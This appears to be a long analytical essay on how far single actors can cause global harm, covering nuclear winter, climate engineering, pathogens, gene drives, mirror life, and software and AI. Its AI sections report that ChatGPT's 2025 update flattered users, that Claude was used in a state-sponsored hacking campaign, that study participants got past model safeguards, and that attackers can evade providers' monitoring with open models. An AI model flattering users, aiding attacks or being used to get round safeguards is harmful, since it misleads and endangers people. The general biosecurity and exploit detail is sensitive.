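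A group from the University of Colorado, Rutgers University and the National Center for Atmospheric Research predicts a nuclear winter. Its early estimates assumed that a city contains about 11 tonnes of fuel per inhabitant and that each bomb would burn as large an area as the Hiroshima bomb did. With these assumptions, the group estimated that the fires would produce up to about 5 million tonnes of soot. According to the National Academies' summary of the results, the world would cool by 1.25°C on average, precipitation would decrease by about a tenth, and the effects would last around ten years.

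In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, simulated the spread of the fire itself, using a generic American suburb for the fuel. Only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 kilometres, and the effect on temperature was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. But when they put 5 million tonnes into their climate model, the simulated climate cooled by as much as 2°C. The two groups therefore broadly agree about how that much soot would affect the climate, but disagree about whether it would rise high enough to do so.

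An American suburb is a poor guide to the centre of Karachi or Mumbai, which has far more people, and probably more to burn, per square kilometre. Hiroshima may also be unrepresentative, since the fire at Nagasaki covered only about a quarter as much area, perhaps because there was less fuel and hills shielded part of the city from the heat. Wagman and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, modelled individual smoke plumes and fed the results into a global climate model. Weak fires, whose smoke rose only 2 to 4 kilometres, hardly changed the climate, but the effect grew as more intense fires sent smoke higher. Intense city fires are possible, as the firestorm that bombing caused in Hamburg in 1943 sent smoke up to an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres. Nobody knows how many of a hundred bombed cities would burn like that.

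The National Academies did no modelling of their own but recommended that researchers run different models on the same scenarios. The largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the 4,400 in the famine study, and the scenarios include targets outside cities. It therefore seems better to treat five billion deaths as a severe case than as a forecast. The National Academies conclude that nobody can yet quantify the precise outcome of any given nuclear war, because the uncertainty grows at each step from the explosions to their effect on harvests.

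A simple calculation suggests that a war between the largest nuclear powers could cause worldwide hunger even if Los Alamos is right about a war between India and Pakistan. If we cut the 150 million tonnes by the factor that separates the two estimates for that smaller war, between 6 and 7 million tonnes would remain. That is more than in the smallest war in the table, which left 255 million people without food. The factor might be quite different, though, for other cities and bigger bombs.

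### Why no group has a bomb

Bostrom reports that no group outside a government is believed ever to have possessed a nuclear weapon. The energy is surprisingly cheap. Nielsen calculates that the electricity equivalent to a kiloton of explosive costs about $50,000, while a large American bomb costs about $8,000 per kiloton, including its share of research and development. The design is not the main obstacle either. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, came to believe that anyone who already had plutonium could make a crude weapon without much difficulty, and he was upset by how simple it seemed.

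The obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the *fissile material*, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that a bomb needs. The rest is chemically almost identical, so a factory has to separate the two by their tiny difference in weight, usually with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium comes from nuclear reactors, and extracting it from the intensely radioactive fuel takes another specialized plant. Such facilities are expensive, need many skilled workers and foreign parts, and are hard to hide from inspectors and satellites. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money, much of it spent on making fissile material.

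A group could try to steal or buy fissile material instead of producing it. In 1994 police in Prague seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. This was too little for a bomb, but it showed that thieves could get some out of a guarded facility. Building a bomb could also become easier if someone found an easier way to enrich uranium. Bostrom therefore advises inventors not to work on laser isotope separation, which might allow smaller plants that are harder to detect.

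Even a group that obtained a nuclear bomb could destroy only part of one city. To cause a worldwide disaster, it would have to provoke governments into using their own weapons, for example by making its attack look as if it came from another state. That is possible in principle, but the worldwide damage would still come from states' arsenals.

Nuclear weapons are therefore strong evidence that the reach of technology has grown, although how strong depends partly on how much the soot from a nuclear war would cool the climate. They give little support to the claim that fewer and fewer people can produce a worldwide effect. More states have nuclear weapons than in 1955, and in some of them one leader can order their use, but that leader depends on an arsenal that only a large organization can build.

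### How to cool the planet

When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991, it put at least 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas turned into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which reflected sunlight and cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. *Stratospheric aerosol injection* would use aircraft to imitate this effect. It would be much simpler than the detailed weather control that von Neumann expected, because it would slightly dim sunlight across the planet rather than control each region's temperature separately.

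The best place to release the particles is in or near the tropics, where rising air helps to spread them over both hemispheres, at an altitude of about 20 kilometres, which is higher than airliners can fly. In 2018 Wake Smith, a former aviation executive, and the economist Gernot Wagner estimated that developing a suitable aircraft and preparing a programme would cost about $3.5 billion. Running the programme would cost an average of $2.25 billion a year for the first 15 years, while it slowly grew. Smith later put the cost of a larger programme at about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling, less than 0.02 per cent of the world's annual output. The estimates cover only delivering the particles, not monitoring, compensation or any harm the particles might do to rainfall and the ozone layer.

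Weitzman chose this as his example of a free driver because of its low price, which comes from how little material it needs. Around ten million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year might cool the world by a degree, whereas people emit some 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. But carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, while the droplets fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them for as long as anyone wanted the cooling. If a programme had been offsetting one degree of warming and suddenly stopped, most of that degree would return within about a decade, several times as fast as the world is warming now. Researchers call this *termination shock*. A government that starts a large programme therefore also commits its successors, and other countries, to continuing it or winding it down slowly.

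### Startups, bans and balloons

Several small organizations have tried to start cooling the climate. Make Sunsets, an American company, releases sulphur dioxide from weather balloons and sells "cooling credits" to pay for it. After it launched balloons in Mexico without permission, the Mexican government announced in 2023 that it would ban such experiments, and in April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded to know what the company was releasing and where. Stardust, an Israeli-American company with much larger ambitions, is developing its own reflective particle. In October 2025 it announced $60 million of new investment and said it hoped to begin outdoor tests in 2026. It says it would deploy the particles only at the request of governments.

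Governments have taken different approaches. In May 2025 the British research agency ARIA announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. The next month Florida made it a crime to release substances into the air to change the weather, temperature or amount of sunlight, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Louisiana also passed a ban, a year after Tennessee did. Belief in secret spraying from airliners, for which there is no good evidence, helped win votes for these laws. Florida can ban releases over its own territory, but it can't keep out particles released over the Pacific. In 2024, governments at the United Nations could not agree even to set up a group of experts on the subject.

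### Could one small actor do it?

In advice to inventors that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom also warns against forms of climate engineering that would let "random individuals" drastically alter the climate. Doing so alone would be extremely difficult with existing methods.

If each Make Sunsets balloon carried two kilograms of sulphur dioxide, cooling the world by a tenth of a degree would take around 500 million balloons a year, or more than a million a day. The company can release the gas without anyone's permission. The gas can spread worldwide, as gas from a leaking refrigerator can, but the amount is too small to have a measurable effect on the climate.

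A billionaire could do better, and dozens of people are rich enough to pay for at least a year of the larger programme, but they would also need aircraft, crews, runways and the right to use a country's airspace. Smith and Wagner's plan requires about 4,000 flights in the first year and more than 60,000 in the fifteenth, when nearly 100 aircraft would be flying. They concluded that nobody could keep such a programme secret and that others could deter it once they had detected it. The first year's flights would cool the world by only a few hundredths of a degree, less than the natural variation from year to year, so other governments would have years to object, impose sanctions or ground the planes before the effect became large.

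Using existing aircraft instead of developing a new one might allow cooling to start sooner. In 2025 researchers led from University College London found that modified large jets could release particles at 13 kilometres near the polar regions, where the stratosphere begins lower down. The particles would fall out sooner, so the same cooling would take about three times as much material. Their example uses 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year to cool the world by 0.6°C. If each jet carried 100 tonnes, that would take 120,000 flights a year, or about 330 a day, making the operation even more conspicuous.

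A determined government could sustain aerosol injection more easily than a private group. It would have its own airports and an air force to protect them, and dozens of governments could afford the programme. A country suffering from deadly heat might also think it was justified, and its neighbours might hesitate to attack it for flying aircraft that were cooling them too. Aerosol injection therefore supports the claim about reach, since a single programme could change the temperature everywhere. It partly supports the claim about numbers, since a middle-sized state could produce a worldwide effect, though a startup or a cult could not. Building a nuclear arsenal large enough to have a worldwide effect has taken a great power or decades of effort.

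Once a cooling programme was running, a small group might find it easier to interrupt it, by sabotaging its aircraft or the factories that supplied them, than to run one of its own. But the particles fall slowly, so the cooling would fade over months rather than days, and any other government with suitable aircraft could take over before most of it was gone.

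## Pathogens, gene drives and other things that copy themselves

A virus can spread without further human effort, unlike aircraft that cool the climate, which have to keep flying. In June 1952 Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French doctor, infected two rabbits on his walled estate west of Paris with myxoma, a South American virus that kills European rabbits. He wanted to rid the estate of rabbits, but by the end of 1954 the disease had killed about 90 per cent of the wild rabbits in France and had spread to neighbouring countries, including Britain.

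Armand-Delille had to infect only two rabbits, because the disease then spread from one rabbit to another. Killing as many with a gun would have taken at least one shot per rabbit. He did not want the disease to spread beyond the walls, which he had expected to contain it.

### From one case to billions

The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. A simple version is

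R = c × p × D × s

Here c is the number of people an infected person meets each day, p is the chance of infecting any one of them, D is the number of days the person stays infectious, and s is the share of people who are not immune. With ten contacts a day, a 6 per cent chance of infecting each one, five infectious days and nobody immune, R is 3.

If each case infects three others and each round of infection takes five days, a single case leads to nine new cases in the second round and 59,049 in the tenth, on day 50. By day 100 the total would pass 5 billion. Starting with 1,000 cases would bring this forward by about a month, but would hardly change how many people eventually caught the disease.

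No real epidemic keeps up this pace, because s falls as people recover and become immune. With an initial R of 3, new cases start to decline once two-thirds of people are immune. But many people are still infectious at that point, so in the simplest models about 94 per cent catch the disease before it dies out. Vaccination lowers s without anyone having to catch the disease.

Changes in behaviour can work sooner. If people halve their contacts, R drops from 3 to 1.5. Leaving immunity aside, the effect depends enormously on when they do it:

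| When people halve their contacts | Total infected by day 100 |
|---|---|
| Never | more than 5 billion |
| From day 50 | about 10 million |
| From the first case | about 10,000 |

If they cut contacts by more than two-thirds, R falls below 1 and the outbreak shrinks.

Distance affects when a disease arrives more than how fast it spreads after that. Suppose cases abroad are tripling every five days when a country begins stopping 99 per cent of infected travellers. Cases abroad will grow a hundredfold in about three weeks, and by then as many infected people will be getting in as before the controls. Covid-19 reached Antarctica, the last continent without a case, in December 2020, at a Chilean base.

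Luck also matters at the start, because R is an average. If one infected person in ten infects 30 others and the rest infect nobody, R is still 3, but an outbreak that begins with one person has about a 90 per cent chance of dying out. This is one reason a single infected laboratory worker usually doesn't start an epidemic.

It is hard, though not impossible, for a disease to both spread widely and kill a large share of the people it infects. The SARS virus of 2003 killed nearly a tenth of the roughly 8,000 people known to have caught it. They were most infectious when visibly ill, so hospitals could isolate them, and the outbreak ended within months. People with Covid-19 often infected others before they had symptoms, but the disease killed a much smaller share of them. A disease that infected 94 per cent of humanity would have to kill about one in six of those infected to reach Bostrom's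 threshold for civilizational devastation. People who saw that happening would probably stay at home even if no government told them to.

### Accidents and attacks

Natural diseases have spread worldwide, and an accidentally released one almost certainly has too. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from about 1950. Influenza viruses normally change every year, so it had probably spent the decades between in a freezer. It may have escaped from a laboratory or come from a vaccine trial that went wrong. It was fairly mild and mostly infected people under 26, because older people had been exposed to it before.

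Other escapes stayed small. In 1978 a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. Health officials traced and vaccinated her contacts, and her mother was the only other person to fall ill. SARS escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing within a year of the 2003 outbreak, and the worst of these accidents led to nine cases. Each time, officials knew which virus they were dealing with, and in Birmingham they already had a vaccine. They would have neither advantage with a new virus that spreads before symptoms appear.

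The idea that a deliberately released pathogen could spread worldwide is conjecture supported by models. No person or government is known to have started a pandemic on purpose. In Clade X, a 2018 exercise run by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a fictional group released an engineered virus that killed 150 million people within 20 months. But the organizers chose how contagious and deadly the virus was. Such an exercise can test how officials would respond, but not whether anyone could make the virus.

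### Gene drives

An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half of its offspring. A *gene drive* is a piece of DNA that gets into more than half, and it can therefore spread through a population even if it does the animals no good. Engineered drives do this by copying themselves from one chromosome to its partner. If a share p of a population's chromosomes carries a perfect drive, the share in the next generation is

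1 − (1 − p)²

If the drive starts on one chromosome in 1,000, it is on 64 per cent after ten generations and 98 per cent after twelve. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at around one in 1,000.

In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London introduced a gene drive that makes females sterile into caged malaria mosquitoes, and the populations collapsed within about a dozen generations. These mosquitoes can go through ten generations in a year. No one is known to have released an engineered drive into the wild, so estimates of how one would spread across a continent come from models. But a natural piece of self-copying DNA, called the P element, spread through the world's wild fruit flies within a few decades in the twentieth century. Laboratory flies descended from flies caught before it spread did not have it.

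Gene drives are much less alarming as weapons than diseases are. They spread only when animals breed, so they stay within one species and perhaps its close relatives. Mutations can make some animals resistant. In humans, a drive would take about 250 years to pass through ten generations. The main danger is ecological, because a drive could alter or eliminate a species everywhere it lives, including in countries that never agreed to its release.

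Refusing to use drives also carries risks, because malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* criticizes some campaigners for describing the risks of drives vividly and the risks of doing nothing hardly at all. The article also reports that Burkina Faso ordered the research consortium Target Malaria to suspend its work there in August 2025. The consortium had just released a small number of modified mosquitoes that contained no drive, with approval from regulators and the local community.

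Researchers are responding by limiting gene drives' ability to copy themselves. *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania* (2026) describes mosquitoes, made in a secure laboratory in Tanzania, that strongly inhibit malaria parasites taken from infected children. Their drive works only when a second strain supplies the enzyme that cuts the DNA, so it cannot spread on its own. Imperial College London's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m* describes plans for field trials that could begin in early 2027, at first using mosquitoes with the antimalarial change but no drive.

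A drive that did spread on its own would raise Weitzman's free-driver problem. Burkina Faso can forbid releases, but it can't keep out mosquitoes from Mali or Ghana. International rules are still vague. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), a draft decision from August 2026, left open even whether to "remind" or "urge" governments to take a precautionary approach. Governments adopted a decision on the subject in Yerevan that October, according to the Convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

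### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. *Mirror life* would use the opposite forms. Existing organisms could not evolve into it, because too many molecules would have to flip at once, but chemists might one day be able to assemble a mirror bacterium.

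In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should. Some of them had themselves hoped to make mirror bacteria, and most had begun as sceptics. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, reason as follows:

1. Immune systems recognize and break down microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. Mirror proteins have already proved hard for the body to cut up and poor at triggering antibodies.
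2. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror one, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it.
3. Most food would have the wrong handedness, but some nutrients have none. The common gut bacterium *E. coli* can live on those alone, so a mirror version should be able to as well.
4. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. A healthy immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying.

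"Confronting risks of mirror life" concludes that scientists cannot rule out lethal infections by mirror bacteria in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The bacteria could also persist in soil and water, so isolating the sick would not end the danger. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems.

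All of this is informed conjecture. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that scientists have made mirror versions of DNA, proteins and parts of a cell's machinery, but no organism that can reproduce. It adds that AI may speed up the work, although there is little data on mirror molecules to train it on. Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to make such an organism was at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates 10 to 30 years.

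Experts also disagree about how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be. At a September 2025 workshop, summarized in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one speaker said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another said that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism. Participants asked whether mirror organisms could survive in the wild and how quickly an immune system would detect them. Researchers can partly answer the question about immune detection by exposing animals or tissue to mirror proteins. Nobody should run the most direct test of survival in the wild, which would be to release a mirror bacterium.

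The response so far has been unusually restrained. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that those who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting on laws and treaties now because they take so long, and treating countermeasures as a limited fallback. Yet *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect.

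One difficulty is deciding where research towards mirror life should stop. Small mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and Adamala and colleagues want that research to continue, but they would forbid making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. One workshop speaker suggested that the limit might have to come earlier, at a mirror ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins. Another thought it was too early to settle on any measures.

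For now, it looks feasible to separate the useful part of mirror biology from the dangerous part, although von Neumann doubted that anyone could do this for any science. Mirror bacteria would have few benefits that chemists could not get in other ways, so we would lose far less by forbidding them than by forbidding gene drives. Hardly anyone could attempt the work, which also helps, but this would change after a first success. Adamala and colleagues expect that removing the safeguards from a deliberately weakened mirror bacterium would be comparatively straightforward, and that others could copy the method.

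### Can AI make up for missing skill?

Making biological weapons has so far required hands-on skill that written instructions do not convey. In 2025, two groups of researchers ran controlled studies of whether AI changes this, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of difficult problems to solve at a computer. Some could use several leading AI models, while others had only the internet. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts without AI were available for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The AI models often did better still when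 they worked alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus, in this case a harmless one. The only training they received was in laboratory safety and how to use AI.

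| | Internet and AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further in the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

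The laboratory study's range ends at 2.62, just below 2.63, where the computer study's begins. The studies measure different things, so this is partly a coincidence, but it illustrates that test scores are a poor guide to what someone can do at a lab bench. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices often can't. They also think videos may teach manual technique better than text.

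The trial's result is less reassuring than the headline figures suggest. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. The models also date from mid-2025, and later ones are much more capable. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some tasks, and participants did not have to combine the steps into one project or get an order past a DNA company's screening.

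In the group without AI, five complete novices finished the core tasks using only the internet, and more than half of the group learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. This counts somewhat against Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view of tacit knowledge, at least for standard procedures in a well-stocked laboratory. It doesn't show that novices could make a weapon, which would take many more steps, without supplied materials.

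AI developers have taken the risk seriously without claiming to have demonstrated it. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials found that Claude models gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards. Anthropic said it could not rule out the need for them. In July, OpenAI also added safeguards to its ChatGPT agent as a precaution, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early warning level for such help. These decisions relied heavily on tests of knowledge and planning.

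AI could also matter in ways other than helping novices. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, points out that scientists have recently used AI to produce novel viruses, and argues for several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon. Besides adding to the number of people who can use existing techniques, AI could help experts design something new that increases the harm each of those people can do. Trials with undergraduates would not detect that increase.

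### The sceptical case and its limits

Sceptics can point out that very few groups have attempted biological attacks and that most, like Aum Shinrikyo, have failed. Contagion is also a drawback for anyone with a limited aim. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh gave 751 people in an Oregon town food poisoning, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. A disease that spread easily from person to person would have reached their own commune. Fear of this deters most people who might otherwise be interested, though it didn't stop the Soviet Union from making smallpox into a weapon.

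A maker also loses control over what the copies become. Natural selection favours the variants that spread best, which may not be the ones an attacker wants. When the Australian government released the myxoma virus in 1950, it at first killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains were more common, because the rabbits they infected lived longer and had more time to infect others. The rabbits also became more resistant.

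Defences are improving too. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first volunteer received an experimental vaccine about nine weeks later. Britain authorized a vaccine that December. Most of the time went on testing and manufacturing, which governments could shorten by preparing in advance. CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. In the worked example above, though, 100 days is enough time for either about 10,000 infections or more than 5 billion, depending on how early people change their behaviour, so even a fast vaccine would rely on early detection.

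These are good reasons to think that a deliberate pandemic is unlikely in any given year. They are weaker reasons to dismiss the risk, because a long record of failures is much less comforting when one success could reach everyone. The risk of losing control did not stop Armand-Delille, who trusted his walls to contain the virus. The tendency towards milder strains is also too slow to rely on. Before it could help the wild rabbits of France, they had lost a share of their population about six times Bostrom's threshold. Rabbits did survive myxoma in both France and Australia, and people, unlike rabbits, can isolate the sick and make vaccines.

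## Software and AI systems

A program can go directly from any computer on the internet to any other, whereas the myxoma virus had to pass from rabbit to rabbit. A signal in an optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to reach the far side of the Earth, and a million copies of a program cost hardly more than one. In Boulding's terms, an attacker loses almost no strength with distance. Targets are also easy to find. The older kind of internet address, which is still very common, has about 4.3 billion possible values, and since 2013 free software has let one person with a single server and a fast connection probe all of them in under an hour.

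Millions of organizations use the same few operating systems, programming languages and security products, so an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against many targets. If 1,000 hospitals each wrote their own records system, and each system had a 1 per cent chance per year of failing disastrously, about ten hospitals would fail each year and the other 990 could take their patients. If all 1,000 shared one system with the same chance of failure, the average would still be ten failures a year, but all the hospitals would fail at once, about once every hundred years.

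Shared code is usually better because more people test it. If sharing cuts each hospital's yearly chance of a software failure to 0.1 per cent, the average across 1,000 hospitals falls to one failure a year, so each hospital has good reason to switch. But if they all switch, they could all fail at once and be unable to help each other, which was very unlikely before.

### Four failures

| Event | Cause | Speed | Extent | Recovery |
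|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | A student's experiment | Across the internet overnight | Perhaps 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet | A few days |
| NotPetya, 2017 | A Russian attack on Ukraine | Through some company networks in minutes | More than 60 countries, about $10 billion in damage | Weeks to months |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A faulty update | 78 minutes until the company withdrew it | 8.5 million computers | About ten days for most |
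| PHP flaws, 2026 | Errors in widely shared code | Millions of attempted attacks within a day | Hundreds of websites offline as a precaution, about two dozen reported break-ins by the end of October | A patch the same day, which many servers may never get |

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program, or worm, on 2 November 1988. The worm checked each computer for a signal that it already had a copy. Morris expected some administrators to fake this signal, so he had the worm install itself one time in seven even when the signal was present. That rate was too high, and computers picked up copy after copy until they could do nothing else. A friend posted an anonymous apology with instructions for stopping the worm, but it reached few people in time because the network was clogged and many sites had disconnected.

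Russian military intelligence deliberately released NotPetya by hiding it in an update to an accounting program that most Ukrainian companies used. The malware wiped computers while displaying a fake ransom demand. It spread inside networks using stolen passwords and an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost control of. It reached other countries through multinational firms with offices in Ukraine. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and also hit Rosneft, the Russian state oil company.

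Maersk had lost every working copy of the directory that controlled access to its network, except one in Ghana, where, by luck, a power cut had taken the machine offline before the attack. Employees flew the data to England, and the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, and on 19 July 2024 a faulty data file made computers crash whenever they started. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes but couldn't send a repair to machines that would not start, so technicians had to fix many of them by hand. At 15 minutes each, repairing all 8.5 million affected computers would take one person more than 1,000 working years. The work went quickly only because thousands of organizations had staff who could work on it at the same time.

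Software failures have wider effects than they used to, mainly because people depend more on computers, and much less because failures spread to a larger share of them. The Morris worm may have infected a tenth of the internet, but hardly anyone outside universities and research laboratories noticed. CrowdStrike's update crashed less than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers and stopped flights on several continents.

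### The PHP flaws

By some estimates, more than 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that a security audit found one of two flaws in PHP in 2024. PHP's developers could not agree on a repair, because each option risked breaking other people's software or causing new problems. Nobody yet knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and work on the repair stalled for months.

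In 2026 researchers using AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI found two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell. A researcher at the security firm Calif reported both on 11 August, and OpenAI and two other companies found the same ones. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this kind of overlap favours the defence. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that if a request hit PHP's memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could exploit this to run commands on a server without logging in.

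The plan was to release the repair to everyone at once, which required many people to keep the secret until then, but several did not. Calif published a demonstration video by mistake. According to the foundation, a software distributor that had received the patch in advance also shipped it early, which let attackers study it while most users were still waiting. The foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. Amazon later found that someone had tried the attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, according to a statement quoted in *PHP2Shell*, a running collection of reports (Tsai, 2026).

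Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it, and millions by the next day. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline. But a German official told Politico that the flaws seemed harder to exploit than expected, and that planners had been "expecting a much faster track of the attackers" (Ana Maria Constantin, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, 2026).

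One explanation, which Tsai also collects, is that the attack had to hit the same slot in a server's memory more than once. That works on a quiet test machine, but on a busy website other visitors' requests keep changing the order. Although the servers all ran the same faulty code, they were not all in the same state, so attackers had to tailor the attack to each kind of target and still do much of the work of attacking targets one by one.

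SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 successful intrusions into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made easy targets. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that the security company Dream found 24 compromised firewalls, two of them apparently in a network affiliated with the US government. Yet more than 22.6 million exposed installations were potentially vulnerable, and by 30 October attackers had not compromised any site that ran on WordPress, the popular publishing system, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*.

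In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, published in December, Irei (2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted. Fast patching surely helped limit the harm, but it can't be the whole explanation. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get the patch, and most of those escaped harm too. Part of the protection was therefore luck, because the flaw was awkward to exploit. The repair is also incomplete. The firm Trail of Bits says it has an unreleased attack that works on ordinary servers. In *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, Arghire (2026) reports that PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of which remained because the first two had not been fully fixed.

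### Why the damage has been recoverable

Wide disruption from software has so far been recoverable. Even the $10 billion in damage from NotPetya was only about 0.01 per cent of the world's output that year, far below Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation. The computers usually survive, somebody has a copy of the data, and people can return to older methods. After hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and switched it back on by hand within hours. Some harm is still permanent, since a patient may die because an operation was cancelled, and some firms never reopen.

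A worse attack would damage equipment as well as data. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges by changing their speed. Large power transformers can take more than a year to replace, so an attack that ruined many of them in several countries at once might cause blackouts that outlast people's reserves of food, fuel and clean water. No one has done this, and because grids differ, such an attack would probably need a lot of tailoring.

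### AI as a tool

AI could tailor attacks to their targets. One attacker tracked by the company Dream began with about 19,000 firewalls, cut the list to 240 and broke into 24. Greig reports that Dream found traces of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Dream attributed the campaign to a Chinese actor, partly because of those models, and thought the preparation showed considerable skill. AI therefore seems to have sped up an attacker who was already capable.

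Anthropic described a similar case in November 2025. A group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in for a few decisions. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes produced supposedly stolen passwords that did not work.

If tailoring the PHP attack took a specialist one working day per server, attacking all 22.6 million installations would occupy roughly 100,000 people for a year. Many servers are set up alike, so the true figure would be much lower, but still far beyond the capacity of a criminal gang. If an AI agent could do the same job for a hypothetical $2 a server, the whole campaign would cost about $45 million. Falling labour costs could thus give a small group the reach that used to require an organization.

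AI agents remove most of the risk that an accomplice will give a plot away. But the company that runs the model can monitor how people use it, which is how Anthropic caught the group. Attackers can avoid this monitoring by running an open model on their own computers.

### AI as a product

More than a billion people use AI, many through a few companies' products, so one developer can change what hundreds of millions of people see within a day. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and endorsed foolish plans. Users complained at once, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

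The speed of this correction fits Nielsen's account of *market-supplied safety*. Companies fix problems when the harm to their customers is quick and visible. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay began repeating racial slurs in 2016, the public failure encouraged later developers to find ways to control their models. Markets do much worse when the harm takes years to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on third parties, as with polluted rivers. The flattery was easy to notice, but a slight slant in the financial or medical advice that a model gives to hundreds of millions of people might go unnoticed for years, with each person losing only a little.

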